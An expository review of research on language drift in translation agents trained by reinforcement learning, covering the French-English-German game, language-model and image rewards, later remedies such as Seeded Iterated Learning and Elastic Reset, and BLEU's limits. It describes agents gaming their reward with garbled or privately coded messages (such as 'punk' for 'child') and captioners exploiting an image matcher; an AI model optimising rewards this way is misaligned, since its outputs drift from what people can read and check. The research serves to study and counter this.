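# Language drift in translation agents fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, and visual grounding as a remedy

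## The translation game and how it measures drift

Language drift is the movement of a model's messages away from natural language, in form or meaning, while training rewards the model for something else. It can happen when a model learns a language in one stage and a task in the next. In the first stage, the model learns to write ordinary English by imitating sentences that people wrote. In the second, the model tries out messages, and reinforcement learning makes those that score well more likely. If the score depends only on success at the task, nothing in the second stage keeps the model's English from drifting.

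In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) had two translation models pass a French sentence through English into German, and rewarded them only for the German. They studied what happened to the English, and tested whether extra rewards for probable English and for messages that match a picture would keep it intact. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), who later used the same game in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, distinguish structural drift, in which grammar is lost (as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?"), from semantic drift, in which a word changes meaning.

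### The trouble with measuring drift in a negotiation

The problem had appeared two years earlier in a bargaining system. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a handful of books, hats and balls. Each person had a private list of what the items were worth, adding up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they made no deal. The researchers first trained a model to imitate the human messages, then had it practise against a partner model, with the points from its final deal as the reward.

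When this second stage updated both models, their messages diverged from human language. Facebook, whose AI lab did the work, wrote in its announcement that the agents "developed their own language for negotiating". To prevent this, Lewis and colleagues froze the partner model and ran one supervised update on human dialogue after every four reinforcement updates.

Lewis and colleagues measured how far the language drifted using perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to what people wrote. On held-out dialogues, it rose from 5.47 before reinforcement learning to 5.86 after. But they point out that the rise need not mean worse English, because the model may have shifted toward different negotiating moves. A model that bargains hard will give low probability to a human concession regardless of grammar.

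In their transcripts, for example, some of the trained models open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer. This could be semantic drift, since "deal" no longer marks a deal, or it could be a tactic. Lewis and colleagues suggest something like the latter. In the human data, messages that open with agreement tend to come at the end of a negotiation, and partners rarely keep haggling after them, so the opening may help get an offer accepted. We can't tell which it is from the transcript, because there is no record of what the agent should have said at that point.

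Translation supplies that record, because the French sentence determines what the English message should say and a human English version is available for comparison. This is why Lee and colleagues chose translation over dialogue, navigation or game-playing.

### French in, German out

In the game, Agent A translates French into English, and Agent B translates that English into German. Lee and colleagues first trained each agent separately on IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks, so both started the game with real English as their common language. They then fine-tuned the pair on image captions from the Multi30k dataset. In each round, Agent A receives a French caption and writes an English message. Agent B receives only that message and translates it into German, and the training compares this translation with a human German caption. The researchers use the human English caption only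 to check Agent A's message afterwards, not for training.

The game's English and German captions come from *Multi30K*, by Elliott, Frank and colleagues (2016). They took English descriptions of some 31,000 photographs and paid professional translators to translate one description of each into German without seeing the photograph. Elliott, Barrault and colleagues (2017), in *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation*, added French translations by 12 crowdworkers, who saw the English, the photograph and a machine translation. There are 29,000 captions for training and 1,014 for development, each in all three languages. The English captions average about 12 words.

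The English captions are the originals, and the captions in the other two languages are translations of them. If Agent A reproduced the human English caption exactly, Agent B would have the same information the German translators had when they wrote the sentence it is trying to match. Plain English is therefore adequate for the task, and if the agents drift from it, the cause must be the training.

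Lee and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the meaning is exactly the same in every language. One German translator, working without the picture, used a verb for floating to describe a girl "gliding" down the street on skates. Such errors make the measurement slightly less precise, but they are present before the game starts, so they can't cause a change during training.

Each agent is a small sequence-to-sequence model with attention, in which one network encodes the source sentence and another writes the translation word by word while weighing different parts of the source. The networks are one-layer GRUs (gated recurrent units, which process a sentence one token at a time and carry a running summary forward) with 256 units. After pretraining, Agent A scored 34.05 BLEU and Agent B scored 21.94 BLEU on development sentences from the talks.

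### The task score and the English score

BLEU scores machine translations from 0 to 100. It measures what share of the translation's word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then combines the four shares into one number and lowers the score if the translation is too short. BLEU pools the counts over a whole test set because single-sentence scores are erratic.

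The game yields two BLEU scores. The task score compares the final German with the human German, and measures how well the agents do what they are rewarded for. The English score compares Agent A's message with the human English caption. Even a good translator will score far below 100, so drift is measured as a fall in the English score from the pretrained agent's starting score.

A garbled message can share more words and word pairs with a reference caption than a good paraphrase does, which limits what the English score can detect. One caption reads "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". Lee and colleagues print the message Agent A sent for it after training on the task reward alone: "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. Of its 13 words, 6 match the reference (the repeats of "table" don't count because the reference has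 the word only once), and 2 of its 12 word pairs match. Readers would accept the invented paraphrase "an elderly man in a dark coat looks at the table", but only 5 of its 11 words and 1 of its 10 pairs match.

For this one sentence, BLEU can't distinguish a fair paraphrase from a garbled message. The problem is smaller over a test set, because the pretrained agent paraphrases too and drift is measured as the change from its score. Even so, Agent A could move towards different but perfectly good wording, and its English score would fall. The score also doesn't separate lost grammar from lost meaning. Lu and colleagues treat it as a measure of overall drift and added a separate test for each. Translation allows an exact measurement of a message's distance from a human sentence, but the distance in meaning has to be inferred from that measurement, with help from reading the messages.

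### The reward, and how it reaches the words

Agent A's reward for a message is

R = log p_B(German | English message)

where p_B is the probability that Agent B, given the message, assigns to the human German caption. The logarithm makes it a sum over the German words. It is a negative number, and closer to zero is better. Lee and colleagues used this rather than BLEU because BLEU belongs to a whole corpus and a reward has to belong to a single message.

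The English message enters this formula only as Agent B's input, so any string that leads Agent B to the right German gets the same reward as a fluent sentence would. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens, a 12-token message can take about 4 × 10^51 forms, nearly all of them gibberish.

Agent A learns from the reward by a policy gradient, in the form called REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. The model samples an output and receives a reward, and each of its weights then changes by

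learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of that output

A reward above the baseline makes the sampled output more likely, and a reward below it makes the output less likely. Williams proved that, on average, such updates never point away from higher expected reward. He also gave a version for sequences with a single reward at the end, in which the same difference between reward and baseline scales the update at every step. Every word in Agent A's message therefore gets equal credit for the whole message's reward, apart from differences in the baseline.

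The full objective that Agent A maximises has three terms, added up over all captions and all word positions t:

```
  a1 × entropy of Agent A's distribution over the next word
− a2 × (R − baseline_t)²
+ a3 × (R − baseline_t) × log p(word_t | earlier words, French)
```

The last line is the policy gradient. The middle line trains the baseline, a small network that predicts the reward from Agent A's internal state at each position. A reward above the baseline is therefore better than expected for this sentence at this point. The entropy term favours spreading probability over many words, which keeps Agent A trying alternatives, whether or not they are English. The three coefficients set the balance between the terms, and Lee and colleagues chose them by searching over possible values.

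Agent B trains by ordinary supervised learning and needs no reinforcement learning. It takes Agent A's message as input and maximises the log-probability of the human German caption given that message, which is also Agent A's reward. Agent A raises this quantity by changing what it writes, and Agent B by changing how it interprets the message. The source sentence and the German caption are both human-written, but neither agent's objective compares the message between them with human text.

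To prevent drift, Lewis and colleagues froze one partner and kept mixing in human dialogue. The unmodified game does neither, so the agents' language can drift. Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which Agent A stays fixed and only Agent B trains on the captions, to see how much the pair can improve without changing the English.

### One update, with invented numbers

Suppose Agent A has just sampled the garbled message about the old man in the black jacket. The wording is real, but the numbers that follow are made up. Agent B gives the human German caption a log-probability of −11, which is 2 higher than the baseline's prediction of −13. The update therefore makes each word of the message, including "teaching", more likely in its position.

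For the third word, after "a old", Agent A might have given "man" a probability of 60%, "teaching" 10%, and all other words together 30%. It computes these probabilities from raw scores, one for each option. The policy gradient raises the raw score of the sampled word, here "teaching", in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. This example uses a step size of 0.5, far larger than a real one, to make the change visible, so the multiplier is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The raw score of "teaching" rises by 0.9, that of "man" falls by 0.6, and that of the rest, treated as one option, falls by 0.3. The new probabilities are 31% for "teaching", 41% for "man" and 28% for the rest.

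If Agent A had instead sampled "an old man in a jacket is looking at the table", which leaves out the colour, Agent B might have scored the German caption at −14. That is 1 below the baseline, so the update would have made those words less likely even though they are good English.

The reward may have come from "black" and "table", with "teaching" merely appearing in the same message. With a fixed Agent B, such accidents should average out over many samples. But Agent B also trains on the same pair, with the garbled message as input and the correct German as output, so "teaching" in that position becomes slightly better evidence for "mann". The next time, the same message might earn −10.5. After enough rounds, "teaching" does lead Agent B to write "mann", so using the word then raises Agent A's reward.

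### The cap on message length

Lee and colleagues found that without a length limit, the messages grew excessively long. The reward gives Agent A no particular reason to produce the end-of-sentence symbol, so it tended to keep repeating the same token. The repetition may even help Agent B, but it lowers the English score because BLEU measures the share of the output that matches the reference, and padding lowers that share even when the words before it are perfect.

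They therefore capped each English message at the length of its French source, and ended it sooner if Agent A produced the end symbol. With length controlled, a fall in the English score must come from the choice and order of words. Agent B needed no cap because its supervised training already teaches it where to end the German sentence.

The cap also restrains drift. Lu and colleagues call it a strong inductive bias, meaning a built-in push towards one kind of solution, and in their runs it slowed the drift without stopping it. Lee and colleagues' version of the game therefore probably understates how far the English would drift without the cap. Their method of choosing final models tended to increase the measured drift, because they stopped each run according to the task score on the development captions, and by then a model's English could be well past its best.

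## What task reward, a language model and images did to the English

Lee and colleagues tried to prevent the drift by adding two terms to Agent A's reward. A language-model reward measures how much the message reads like English, and an image reward measures how well it describes the caption's photograph. They trained the agents with neither term, with each alone, and with both.

### The two added rewards

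With both additions, the reward for a message is

```
R = log p_B(German | message)
  + β_LM × log p_LM(message)
  + β_G  × log p_G(image | message)
```

The first line is the task reward, and the two β values set how much the additions count.

The probability p_LM comes from a small recurrent network that Lee and colleagues trained to predict the next word of English text. Its logarithm is a sum over the words of the message, so every improbable word lowers the total, and a message like "Table table table" scores badly. But the network receives only the message, without the French or the photograph, so its score can't depend on whether the message fits the caption.

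Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example where Agent A must convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no added reward, the agents might settle on "floopy globber". With the language-model reward added, they might settle on "democracy is a political system", which is good English. If Agent B has learned to translate that sentence into a German one about elephants, the sentence also earns the task reward.

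A language model can penalise a changed meaning only if the new word is less probable. Suppose (these numbers are made up) that it gives "a child sitting on a rock" a log-probability of −20 and "a punk sitting on a rock" −24. With β_LM at 0.1, "punk" lowers Agent A's reward by 0.4. If Agent B gives the correct German a log-probability 1 higher after "punk" than after "child", the total reward is still higher for "punk".

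The image reward comes from a matching model of the kind Faghri, Fleet and colleagues introduced in *VSE++* (2017). One network turns a photograph into a vector, another turns a caption into a vector of the same length, and the inner product of the two measures how well they match. The model is trained so that the right caption for a photograph scores higher, by a set margin, than the best-matching wrong caption in the batch, and likewise for the right photograph for a caption. Lee and colleagues write the reward as a log-probability but also call it a ranking loss, and they don't explain how they convert between the two. Either way, a message should score well if it fits its own photograph better than it fits others.

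The sentence about democracy would fail this test. The paper's example of a message that satisfies both rewards is "a pair of elephants and a large feline". "A large feline" is vaguer than "a lion", but the message would probably still pick out the right photograph.

A few nouns and a colour are often enough to tell one photograph from another, so a model that matches captions to photographs can do well while missing much of what a sentence means. Shi, Mao and colleagues tested one such model, VSE++, by mixing altered captions in with the real ones (*Learning Visually-Grounded Semantics from Contrastive Adversarial Samples*, 2018). With only the real captions, a correct caption was among the ten best matches for 92.4% of photographs. This fell to 89.1% when they added captions with a changed noun, 82.3% with a changed number, and 80.0% with changed relations, as when "a person feeding a cat"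 becomes "a cat feeding a person". An image reward is therefore a better check on which things a message mentions than on how many there are or who does what to whom.

### What happened to the two scores

Lee and colleagues trained the language model on four sets of text: Wikipedia articles (WikiText103), captions from the photograph collection MS COCO, captions from the collection Flickr30k, and all three combined. The table gives BLEU scores on the Multi30k captions. For the versions that trained Agent A, the scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

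| Training | English score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents, no further training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Agent A fixed, only Agent B trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward alone | 12.38 (0.67) | 24.51 (1.48) |
| Task + images | 14.20 (1.58) | 26.23 (1.08) |
| Task + language model (Wikipedia) | 21.63 (1.25) | 26.88 (0.12) |
| Task + language model (MS COCO) | 25.05 (1.40) | 27.66 (0.34) |
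| Task + language model (Flickr30k) | 24.85 (1.14) | 27.60 (0.27) |
| Task + language model (all three) | 23.60 (1.05) | 27.67 (0.39) |
| Task + both (Wikipedia) | 23.65 (1.91) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| Task + both (MS COCO) | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.86 (0.24) |
| Task + both (Flickr30k) | 25.99 (1.62) | 27.82 (0.41) |
| Task + both (all three) | 24.75 (0.40) | 28.08 (0.73) |
| One model, French directly to German | – | 30.73 |

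Lee and colleagues report that the task reward alone raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. Their baseline is the pretrained pair of agents, which had been trained on talks but never on captions. Most of the gain comes from Agent B adapting to captions, since German improves by 6 of the 8 points with Agent A fixed. Letting Agent A change its English added only 2.1 points in German and lost 14.8 in English. Even the 2.1 points are somewhat uncertain, because the task score had a standard deviation of 1.48 across the three runs.

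Each reward added to limit drift raised both the German and English scores, so the drifted English was a poor code even for producing German. With the MS COCO language model and images, the agents scored 5.5 points higher in German and less than 1 point lower in English than the version with Agent A fixed. Lee and colleagues suggest that these rewards help by shrinking the space of messages. This is plausible, because Agent A can sample only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and Agent B starts out able to read the English ones.

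They also tracked the messages' probability under the Wikipedia language model during training. Agents trained with the language-model reward alone sent slightly more probable messages than agents trained with both rewards, but their English score was lower. Of the measurements, this result is the closest to the democracy example, because the messages were more fluent on average but further from what the human captions say.

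### How the words changed

Training on the task reward alone made the messages repetitive. On the Multi30k development captions, the share of distinct tokens in a message fell from 87% for the pretrained agent to 65%. Across the whole set, however, the number of distinct tokens rose from 2,867 to 3,197. The agent used common words less and rare words more, which flattened the word-frequency distribution. Lee and colleagues guess that common words do little to distinguish one caption from another, so the task reward does little to preserve them.

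The language-model reward had the opposite effect, making Agent A rely too heavily on the most frequent tokens. Its vocabulary on the development captions shrank to 2,438. On the talks, the quotation mark became its second most frequent token. Quotation marks are common in language models' training text but rare in captions. With the image reward added, they dropped out of the twenty most frequent tokens, and the token frequencies came closest to the pretrained agent's. The vocabulary recovered only slightly, to 2,550.

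For several types of word, Lee and colleagues also counted how often Agent A produced a word when the human English contained it, using the development sentences from the talks.

| Type of word | Task reward alone | Task + language model | Task + both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Full stop | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Determiners ("a", "the") | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
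| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The language model restored much of the grammar but hardly any of the content. Recall of nouns and verbs rose by one point, and recall of adjectives fell by 11. Adding images restored recall of adjectives and raised recall of verbs by 8 points. This is consistent with what the two rewards measure. An adjective usually makes a sentence less probable, so leaving it out tends to raise the language-model reward, while a word like "black" or "red" makes it easier to match the sentence to its photograph. I think this table is stronger evidence that images preserve meaning than the difference in English scores, but it omits the pretrained agent and doesn't report variation between runs.

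The clearest semantic drift that Lee and colleagues found was in a model trained on the task reward alone, which used "punk" to mean "child". For a French caption about a child sitting on a rock, Agent A wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and Agent B produced the correct German, "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen". The development set has 35 captions whose human English contains "child", and the model wrote "punk" in 15 of them. Nothing in the training data connects the two words, so the agents must have established the new meaning between themselves. Lee and colleagues saw such swaps less often with the language-model reward, and never with both rewards. They give a count only for "punk", so it is unclear how much of the vocabulary changed meaning.

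### One caption under three rewards

The caption about the old man in the black jacket shows what each reward leaves out.

| Reward | Agent A's English | Agent B's German, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone | a old teaching black watching on the table table table … | an elderly man in a black shirt looks at the table |
| Task + language model | a old man in a jacket looking on the table . ” ” | an old man wearing a jacket watches a table |
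| Task + both | an old man in a black jacket looking on the table . | an elderly man in a black jacket looks at the table |

The first message has no word for a man or for a jacket. Agent B still wrote "mann" (man), either because "teaching" had come to mean that or because an old person in a caption is usually a man. It then wrote "hemd" (shirt), perhaps because the message contained no better clue. Some of the task score therefore reflects what Agent B has learned about captions in general, and a correct German word doesn't prove that the English message conveyed its meaning.

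With the language-model reward, the message mentions the man and the jacket again, but it omits the colour and ends in two stray quotation marks. With both rewards, the message is complete. It also has "an old man" where the language-model version has "a old man". There is no obvious reason for the article to affect the matcher's score, so that improvement may just be variation between models.

In Lee and colleagues' other example, the French describes an American football player in white and red talking to a coach. The agents trained with both rewards sent "a football player in white and red talking to a coach", which Lee and colleagues call flawless, but Agent B translated "football player" as "fußballspieler", which normally means a soccer player. The agents trained on the task reward alone sent a jumble that included "football american", and their German kept the right sport but turned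 the coach into a player. The fluent message was better overall, but it left out "American", which the garbled one kept, and the image reward did not prevent this.

### How much the images contributed

Adding the image reward to a language-model reward raised the English score by 2.0 points with the Wikipedia model and by 1.1 to 1.2 with each of the other three. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs. With the Wikipedia model, the standard deviation was 1.25 without images and 1.91 with them. Each gain is only 1.0 to 1.8 standard errors, so none is convincing by itself. But the average gain is 1.4 points, or about 2.7 standard errors if the runs are independent, so the image reward probably does improve the score.

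Lee and colleagues tested the difference with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems sentence by sentence, on repeated resamples of the test set. The systems differed significantly for all four language models (p < 0.02). But Lee and colleagues used only the run with the median task score for each system, so the test indicates that these two trained models would probably differ on other captions too. It doesn't show whether two new training runs would differ in the same way, which is the larger uncertainty with three runs per system.

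Readers might not notice a gain of 1 or 2 BLEU points. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared BLEU differences with human judgements of thousands of pairs of translation systems. When one system was an improved version of the other, a 2-point gain agreed with the human ranking about 90% of the time. For unrelated systems, the figure was about 55%, close to chance. Lee and colleagues' agents are variants of one system, so the 90% figure is the better guide for the 2-point gain, and the smaller gains would be less reliable. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) is more discouraging, finding that human assessors judged about a quarter of system pairs separated by 3 to 5 points to be of similar quality.

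Without a language model, the image reward barely helped. The English BLEU score rose from 12.38 to 14.20, still 13 points below its level before fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to BLEU, which mainly measures surface form, so the messages may have kept more meaning than the score shows. However, later work on image captioning suggests that the language does deteriorate.

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) rewarded a captioning model only for how well its captions matched the image, as scored by CLIP, a much stronger matcher. The share of captions that retrieved the right image first rose from 21.8% to 42.5%, compared with 29.5% for human captions. But BLEU fell from 32.5 to 6.2, and one caption ended in "a terminal window motion position area motionn". Adding a reward for grammar raised BLEU to 16.9 and lowered retrieval to 35.8%, still above the figure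 for human captions. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) reports the same repetition and broken grammar from CLIP-based rewards. An image reward can therefore cause drift too, towards strings that the matcher scores highly.

The choice of text for the language model mattered more than the images. Replacing Wikipedia with MS COCO captions raised the English score by 3.4 points, while adding images to the Wikipedia model raised it by 2.0. The score compares the messages with captions, so training the language model on captions pushes the messages towards the phrasing that scores well. Lee and colleagues also trained a language model on Wikipedia, MS COCO and Flickr30k together, to check whether images still help when the language model is "much stronger". This is a weak check, because that model gave a lower English score than either the MS COCO or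 the Flickr30k model. Those two are harder to improve on, and adding images still raised their scores by 1.2 and 1.1 points.

Lee and colleagues trained the matcher on captions too, and these came from Flickr30k, the same source as the game's captions. Flickr30k has five English captions for each photograph, and the translations in Multi30k are based on one of the five, as Elliott and colleagues explain. For the training photographs, the matcher had therefore learned from the same English captions that the agents are not shown in the game. Lee and colleagues stress that their pretraining and fine-tuning data don't overlap, which is true of the talks and the game's captions but not of the data used to train the matcher that supplies this reward. The matcher was probably not trained on the test captions, because the usual split of Flickr30k has the same sizes as that of Multi30k, and training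 on that split would have excluded them.

The overlap seems to matter little for the language-model reward, since the MS COCO model did slightly better than the Flickr30k model without being trained on any of the game's captions. The image reward can't be compared in this way because every version used the Flickr30k matcher. Some of the gain attributed to the images could come from the caption text that the matcher learned alongside them. A matcher trained on MS COCO would have helped to separate the two effects.

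Finally, no human raters judged the messages. The evidence that images preserve meaning consists of BLEU, word counts and a few examples that Lee and colleagues read themselves. BLEU can differ sharply from human judgments of this kind of text. In the CLIP study, human raters preferred captions from the model trained with image and grammar rewards to those from a model trained directly on similarity to human captions, by 51% to 31%, although the first model scored 16.9 on BLEU and the second 38.2. Captions vary more than translations do, so the disagreement should be smaller in the translation game. Still, it would have been easy to ask people what each of Agent A's messages described, which would have directly tested whether the English kept its meaning.

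## Repetitions of the experiment and rival remedies

Lee and colleagues claimed that training on the task reward alone makes the English drift and that an image reward reduces the drift. These claims need separate tests. Other researchers have repeated the translation game several times and found drift each time, though the amount varied widely. They compared remedies of their own but never tested the image reward.

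### The first repetition

Lee and colleagues submitted an earlier version of *Countering Language Drift via Grounding* to ICLR 2019. The ICLR Reproducibility Challenge (2019) invited people to try to replicate the experiments in a submission, and the GitHub user JACKHAHA363 chose this one. For *Submission for #97* (2019), JACKHAHA363 wrote new code for the agents and trained them on the task reward alone, searching over the learning rate and the weight of the entropy term. The English drifted again. The scores were somewhat better than those Lee and colleagues had reported for this training, but still below those they reported with the added rewards.

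One of the challenge's reviewers highlighted the finding that normalising the reward by length is essential, which the paper had not explicitly mentioned. Without normalisation, long captions would get a lower reward than short ones, however good the message. JACKHAHA363 could not match the pretraining scores and suspected the learning-rate schedule, which the paper did not fully specify. The mismatch has little bearing on whether drift happens, because each agent's drift is measured from its own starting score.

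Another reviewer objected that the paper's main result was the remedy, not the drift, which earlier work had already led people to expect. JACKHAHA363 agreed that the report did not reproduce the main claim. The report had not tested the image reward, and the experiments with a language-model reward were still under way.

### Seeded Iterated Learning

The next repetition probably involved some of the same people, because Lu and colleagues released their code from the same GitHub account. They also had Lee and colleagues' original code. Their remedy, Seeded Iterated Learning, borrows from a theory of how human languages stay regular: each generation learns from a limited number of examples, so regular patterns survive and oddities tend to die out. It starts from the pretrained agents, called the students, and repeats four steps:

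1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the translation game for 4,000 updates, with good German as the only goal. Their English starts to drift.
3. Let the teacher Agent A translate French captions, and train the student Agent A to imitate its English for 200 updates.
4. Hold the student Agent A fixed, and train the student Agent B for 300 updates to turn its messages into the right German.

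The student should learn what the teacher does consistently, including better translations of captions, and miss much of the noise because 200 updates are too few to memorise it. After pretraining, the method uses no human English. Lu and colleagues checked the mechanism with a language model, which in most rounds assigned higher probability to the student's messages than to the teacher's.

They also replaced REINFORCE with the Gumbel-softmax straight-through estimator. Agent A adds random noise to its word scores and sends the word with the highest result. Training then passes the gradient of the German error back through Agent B into Agent A, as if Agent A had sent a smooth blend of words. Each word gets its own correction, whereas REINFORCE credits every word with the reward of the whole message. The English still drifted, so giving every word the same reward can't be the only cause.

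The table gives their scores. The last column shows how often an image matcher, given Agent A's message, picked the right photograph out of 20. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Training | Task score | English score | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents | 15.7 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Agent A fixed | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.9% |
| Task alone | 27.1 | 14.5 | 9.7% |
| Task alone, length cap | 26.9 | 23.4 | 18.9% |
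| Supervised mixing, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 13.6% |
| Supervised mixing, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 23.7% |
| Supervised mixing, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 23.5% |
| Seeded Iterated Learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 21.7% |

Training on the task alone raised the German score by about 11.3 points. It lowered the English score by 10.2 points according to the paper's text, but by 14.9 according to the scores in its table. With the length cap, the English score fell by 6.0 points. Seeded Iterated Learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level.

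Supervised mixing, which keeps training Agent A on human translations during the game, did almost as well at a weight of 1. It scored 0.9 points lower in German and 0.3 higher in English, so the more elaborate method had only a small advantage. Its messages could still be bad, especially with rare words. For "a man in a harness climbing a rock wall", the agent sent "a man that the datawall of the datad".

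Lu and colleagues also switched from their method to ordinary training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps. Each time, the English score began to fall sharply while the German kept improving. This is good evidence that optimising the task causes the drift, because it rules out an unstable start as the explanation.

They also asked people to judge the messages, which Lee and colleagues had not done. Twenty-two participants chose between pairs of English sentences, sometimes with the French in view. Participants preferred the pretrained agent's message to the drifted one 75% of the time when the French was shown and 84% when it was not. They preferred Seeded Iterated Learning to the pretrained agent in 60% of comparisons with the French shown, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), since there were only about 30 comparisons per pair of methods.

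Lu and colleagues also compared Seeded Iterated Learning with reward shaping, using Lee and colleagues' language-model reward with a model trained on MS COCO captions. Reward shaping improved both scores over training on the task alone, but left more drift than Seeded Iterated Learning. A KL penalty, which adds an entropy term to that reward, did worse than training on the task alone. They did not add images to either remedy. Their table lists Lee and colleagues' result with the language-model and visual-grounding rewards combined, but that result comes from differently pretrained agents and a different gradient method.

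Longer training exposed problems with both supervised mixing and Seeded Iterated Learning. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports that with supervised mixing, the English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then collapsed, and giving the human translations more weight only delayed this. The collapse came as the gradients from the game and from the human translations began to point in opposite directions. Seeded Iterated Learning avoided the collapse, but its agents gave lower probability to human sentences. Mixing human translations into the teachers' training also avoided the collapse and produced the highest English score, though supervised mixing alone still predicted human sentences better.

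### Elastic Reset

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, tried a simpler remedy. Alongside Agent A, they keep a running average of its weights, and they periodically move both the agent and the average back:

```
after every update:   average ← (1 − η) × agent + η × average
every n updates:      agent   ← average
                      average ← pretrained agent
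```

In the translation game they set η to 0.99 and n to 23,000, which gave two resets in 50,000 updates. They trained with REINFORCE, with a very small KL penalty in the Elastic Reset runs. They also replaced the recurrent networks with six-layer Transformers, the design behind current language models. The scores are averages of five runs, with the variation between runs in brackets.

| Training | Task score | English score |
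|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| Agent A fixed | 30.8 (0.2) | 36.3 (0.1) |
| REINFORCE, task alone | 33.2 (0.3) | 29.6 (0.3) |
| + KL penalty | 33.2 (0.2) | 30.8 (0.4) |
| + supervised mixing | 32.2 (0.3) | 35.2 (1.0) |
| + Seeded Iterated Learning | 28.2 (0.4) | 27.3 (4.4) |
| + Elastic Reset | 32.9 (0.1) | 36.3 (0.1) |

Elastic Reset kept the English score at its starting level and lost only 0.3 points in German. With η at 0.99, the pretrained agent's share of the average falls to 0.004% after 1,000 updates, so a reset at 23,000 updates returns Agent A to a blend of its own weights from the last few hundred updates, with effectively none of the pretrained weights. A version that never reset the average to the pretrained agent did equally well (32.9 and 36.3). In this game, the benefit may come mostly from averaging out noise in recent updates.

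REINFORCE lost 6.7 points of English relative to a fixed Agent A, and the KL penalty recovered only 1.2 of them. Noukhovitch and colleagues computed the penalty with a language model trained on the English of the talks, following Lee and colleagues, whose language-model reward had recovered 9 of 14.8 points even with a model trained on Wikipedia. The choice of training text therefore can't explain the whole gap between the two results.

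The result for Seeded Iterated Learning contradicts the 2020 paper. Here the method scored below plain REINFORCE in both languages. With recurrent networks like the original's, it again did worse than REINFORCE, and its English score fell 4.9 points from the pretrained level. Noukhovitch and colleagues say they worked with Lu and colleagues for many months and still could not reproduce the gains. They never saw a student Agent A outperform the teacher it imitated, which was a basic finding in 2020. They attribute this to differences in the pretrained models. Unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation, since Florian Strub and Aaron Courville are co-authors of both papers. At best, the method works under conditions that nobody has identified.

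### How much the English drifts

The amount of drift from the task alone varies by a factor of almost six.

| Experiment | Change in English score | Change in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: REINFORCE, length cap | −14.8 | +8.2 |
| Lu and colleagues: Gumbel, no cap | −14.9 | +11.4 |
| Lu and colleagues: Gumbel, length cap | −6.0 | +11.3 |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues: REINFORCE, recurrent networks | −2.6 | +12.3 |
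| Noukhovitch and colleagues: REINFORCE, Transformers | −6.6 | +9.4 |

Noukhovitch and colleagues' recurrent networks are the closest match to the 2019 experiment, and they drifted least. They also lost much less English for each point of German gained. Letting Agent A change its English, rather than keeping it fixed, raised the German score by 5.2 points and lowered the English score by 2.6. In the 2019 experiment, it raised the German score by 2.1 points and lowered the English score by 14.8.

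Noukhovitch and colleagues list several differences that might matter. They used a running average of past rewards as the baseline instead of a trained network, and they prepared the captions slightly differently. They calculated BLEU with a standard tool, whereas earlier researchers wrote their own, so the absolute numbers aren't comparable. Their agents also translated better to begin with. Agent A scored 38.5 on the talks after pretraining, compared with 34.1 in 2019.

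Their preferred explanation is that earlier researchers kept training after the German score had levelled off, and the extra updates only added drift. This doesn't fully fit, because Lee and colleagues used the German score to decide when to stop, and Lu and colleagues reported each run at its highest German score. But if the German score barely changes for thousands of updates, its highest point can come late, after the English has already drifted a long way.

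Measuring drift from the pretrained score also misses part of the decline. In the Transformer runs, the English score first rose as the agents adapted from talks to captions, and fell only later. An agent's score can therefore fall well below its peak and still end near where it started.

These repetitions make it very likely that the task reward causes drift in this game, and show that 15 points is not a typical amount. They are not fully independent because the teams overlap, although Noukhovitch and colleagues used a different software library and different networks.

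### Drift in other tasks

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, found drift in a game where a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out. On difficult pairs, people reading the pretrained speaker's captions picked the right scene 78% of the time. After the speaker had trained with a partner to succeed at the game, the partner picked the right scene 82% of the time, but people did so only 62% of the time.

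Besides structural and semantic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues describe pragmatic drift, in which the agents read more into a message than a person would. To isolate it, they restricted the speaker to captions written by people. One message, "Mike has a hat", was true of both scenes the partner had to choose between, yet the partner picked the right one. The message was good English and accurate, but the agents had given it a private meaning.

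One rival remedy is to freeze the captioning model, draw 20 captions from it, and use the reward only to train a reranker that picks among them. The reward can't damage the English because it never changes the model that writes the captions. People who read the best reranker's messages were right 86% of the time, but a reranker can only choose from what the frozen model already produces.

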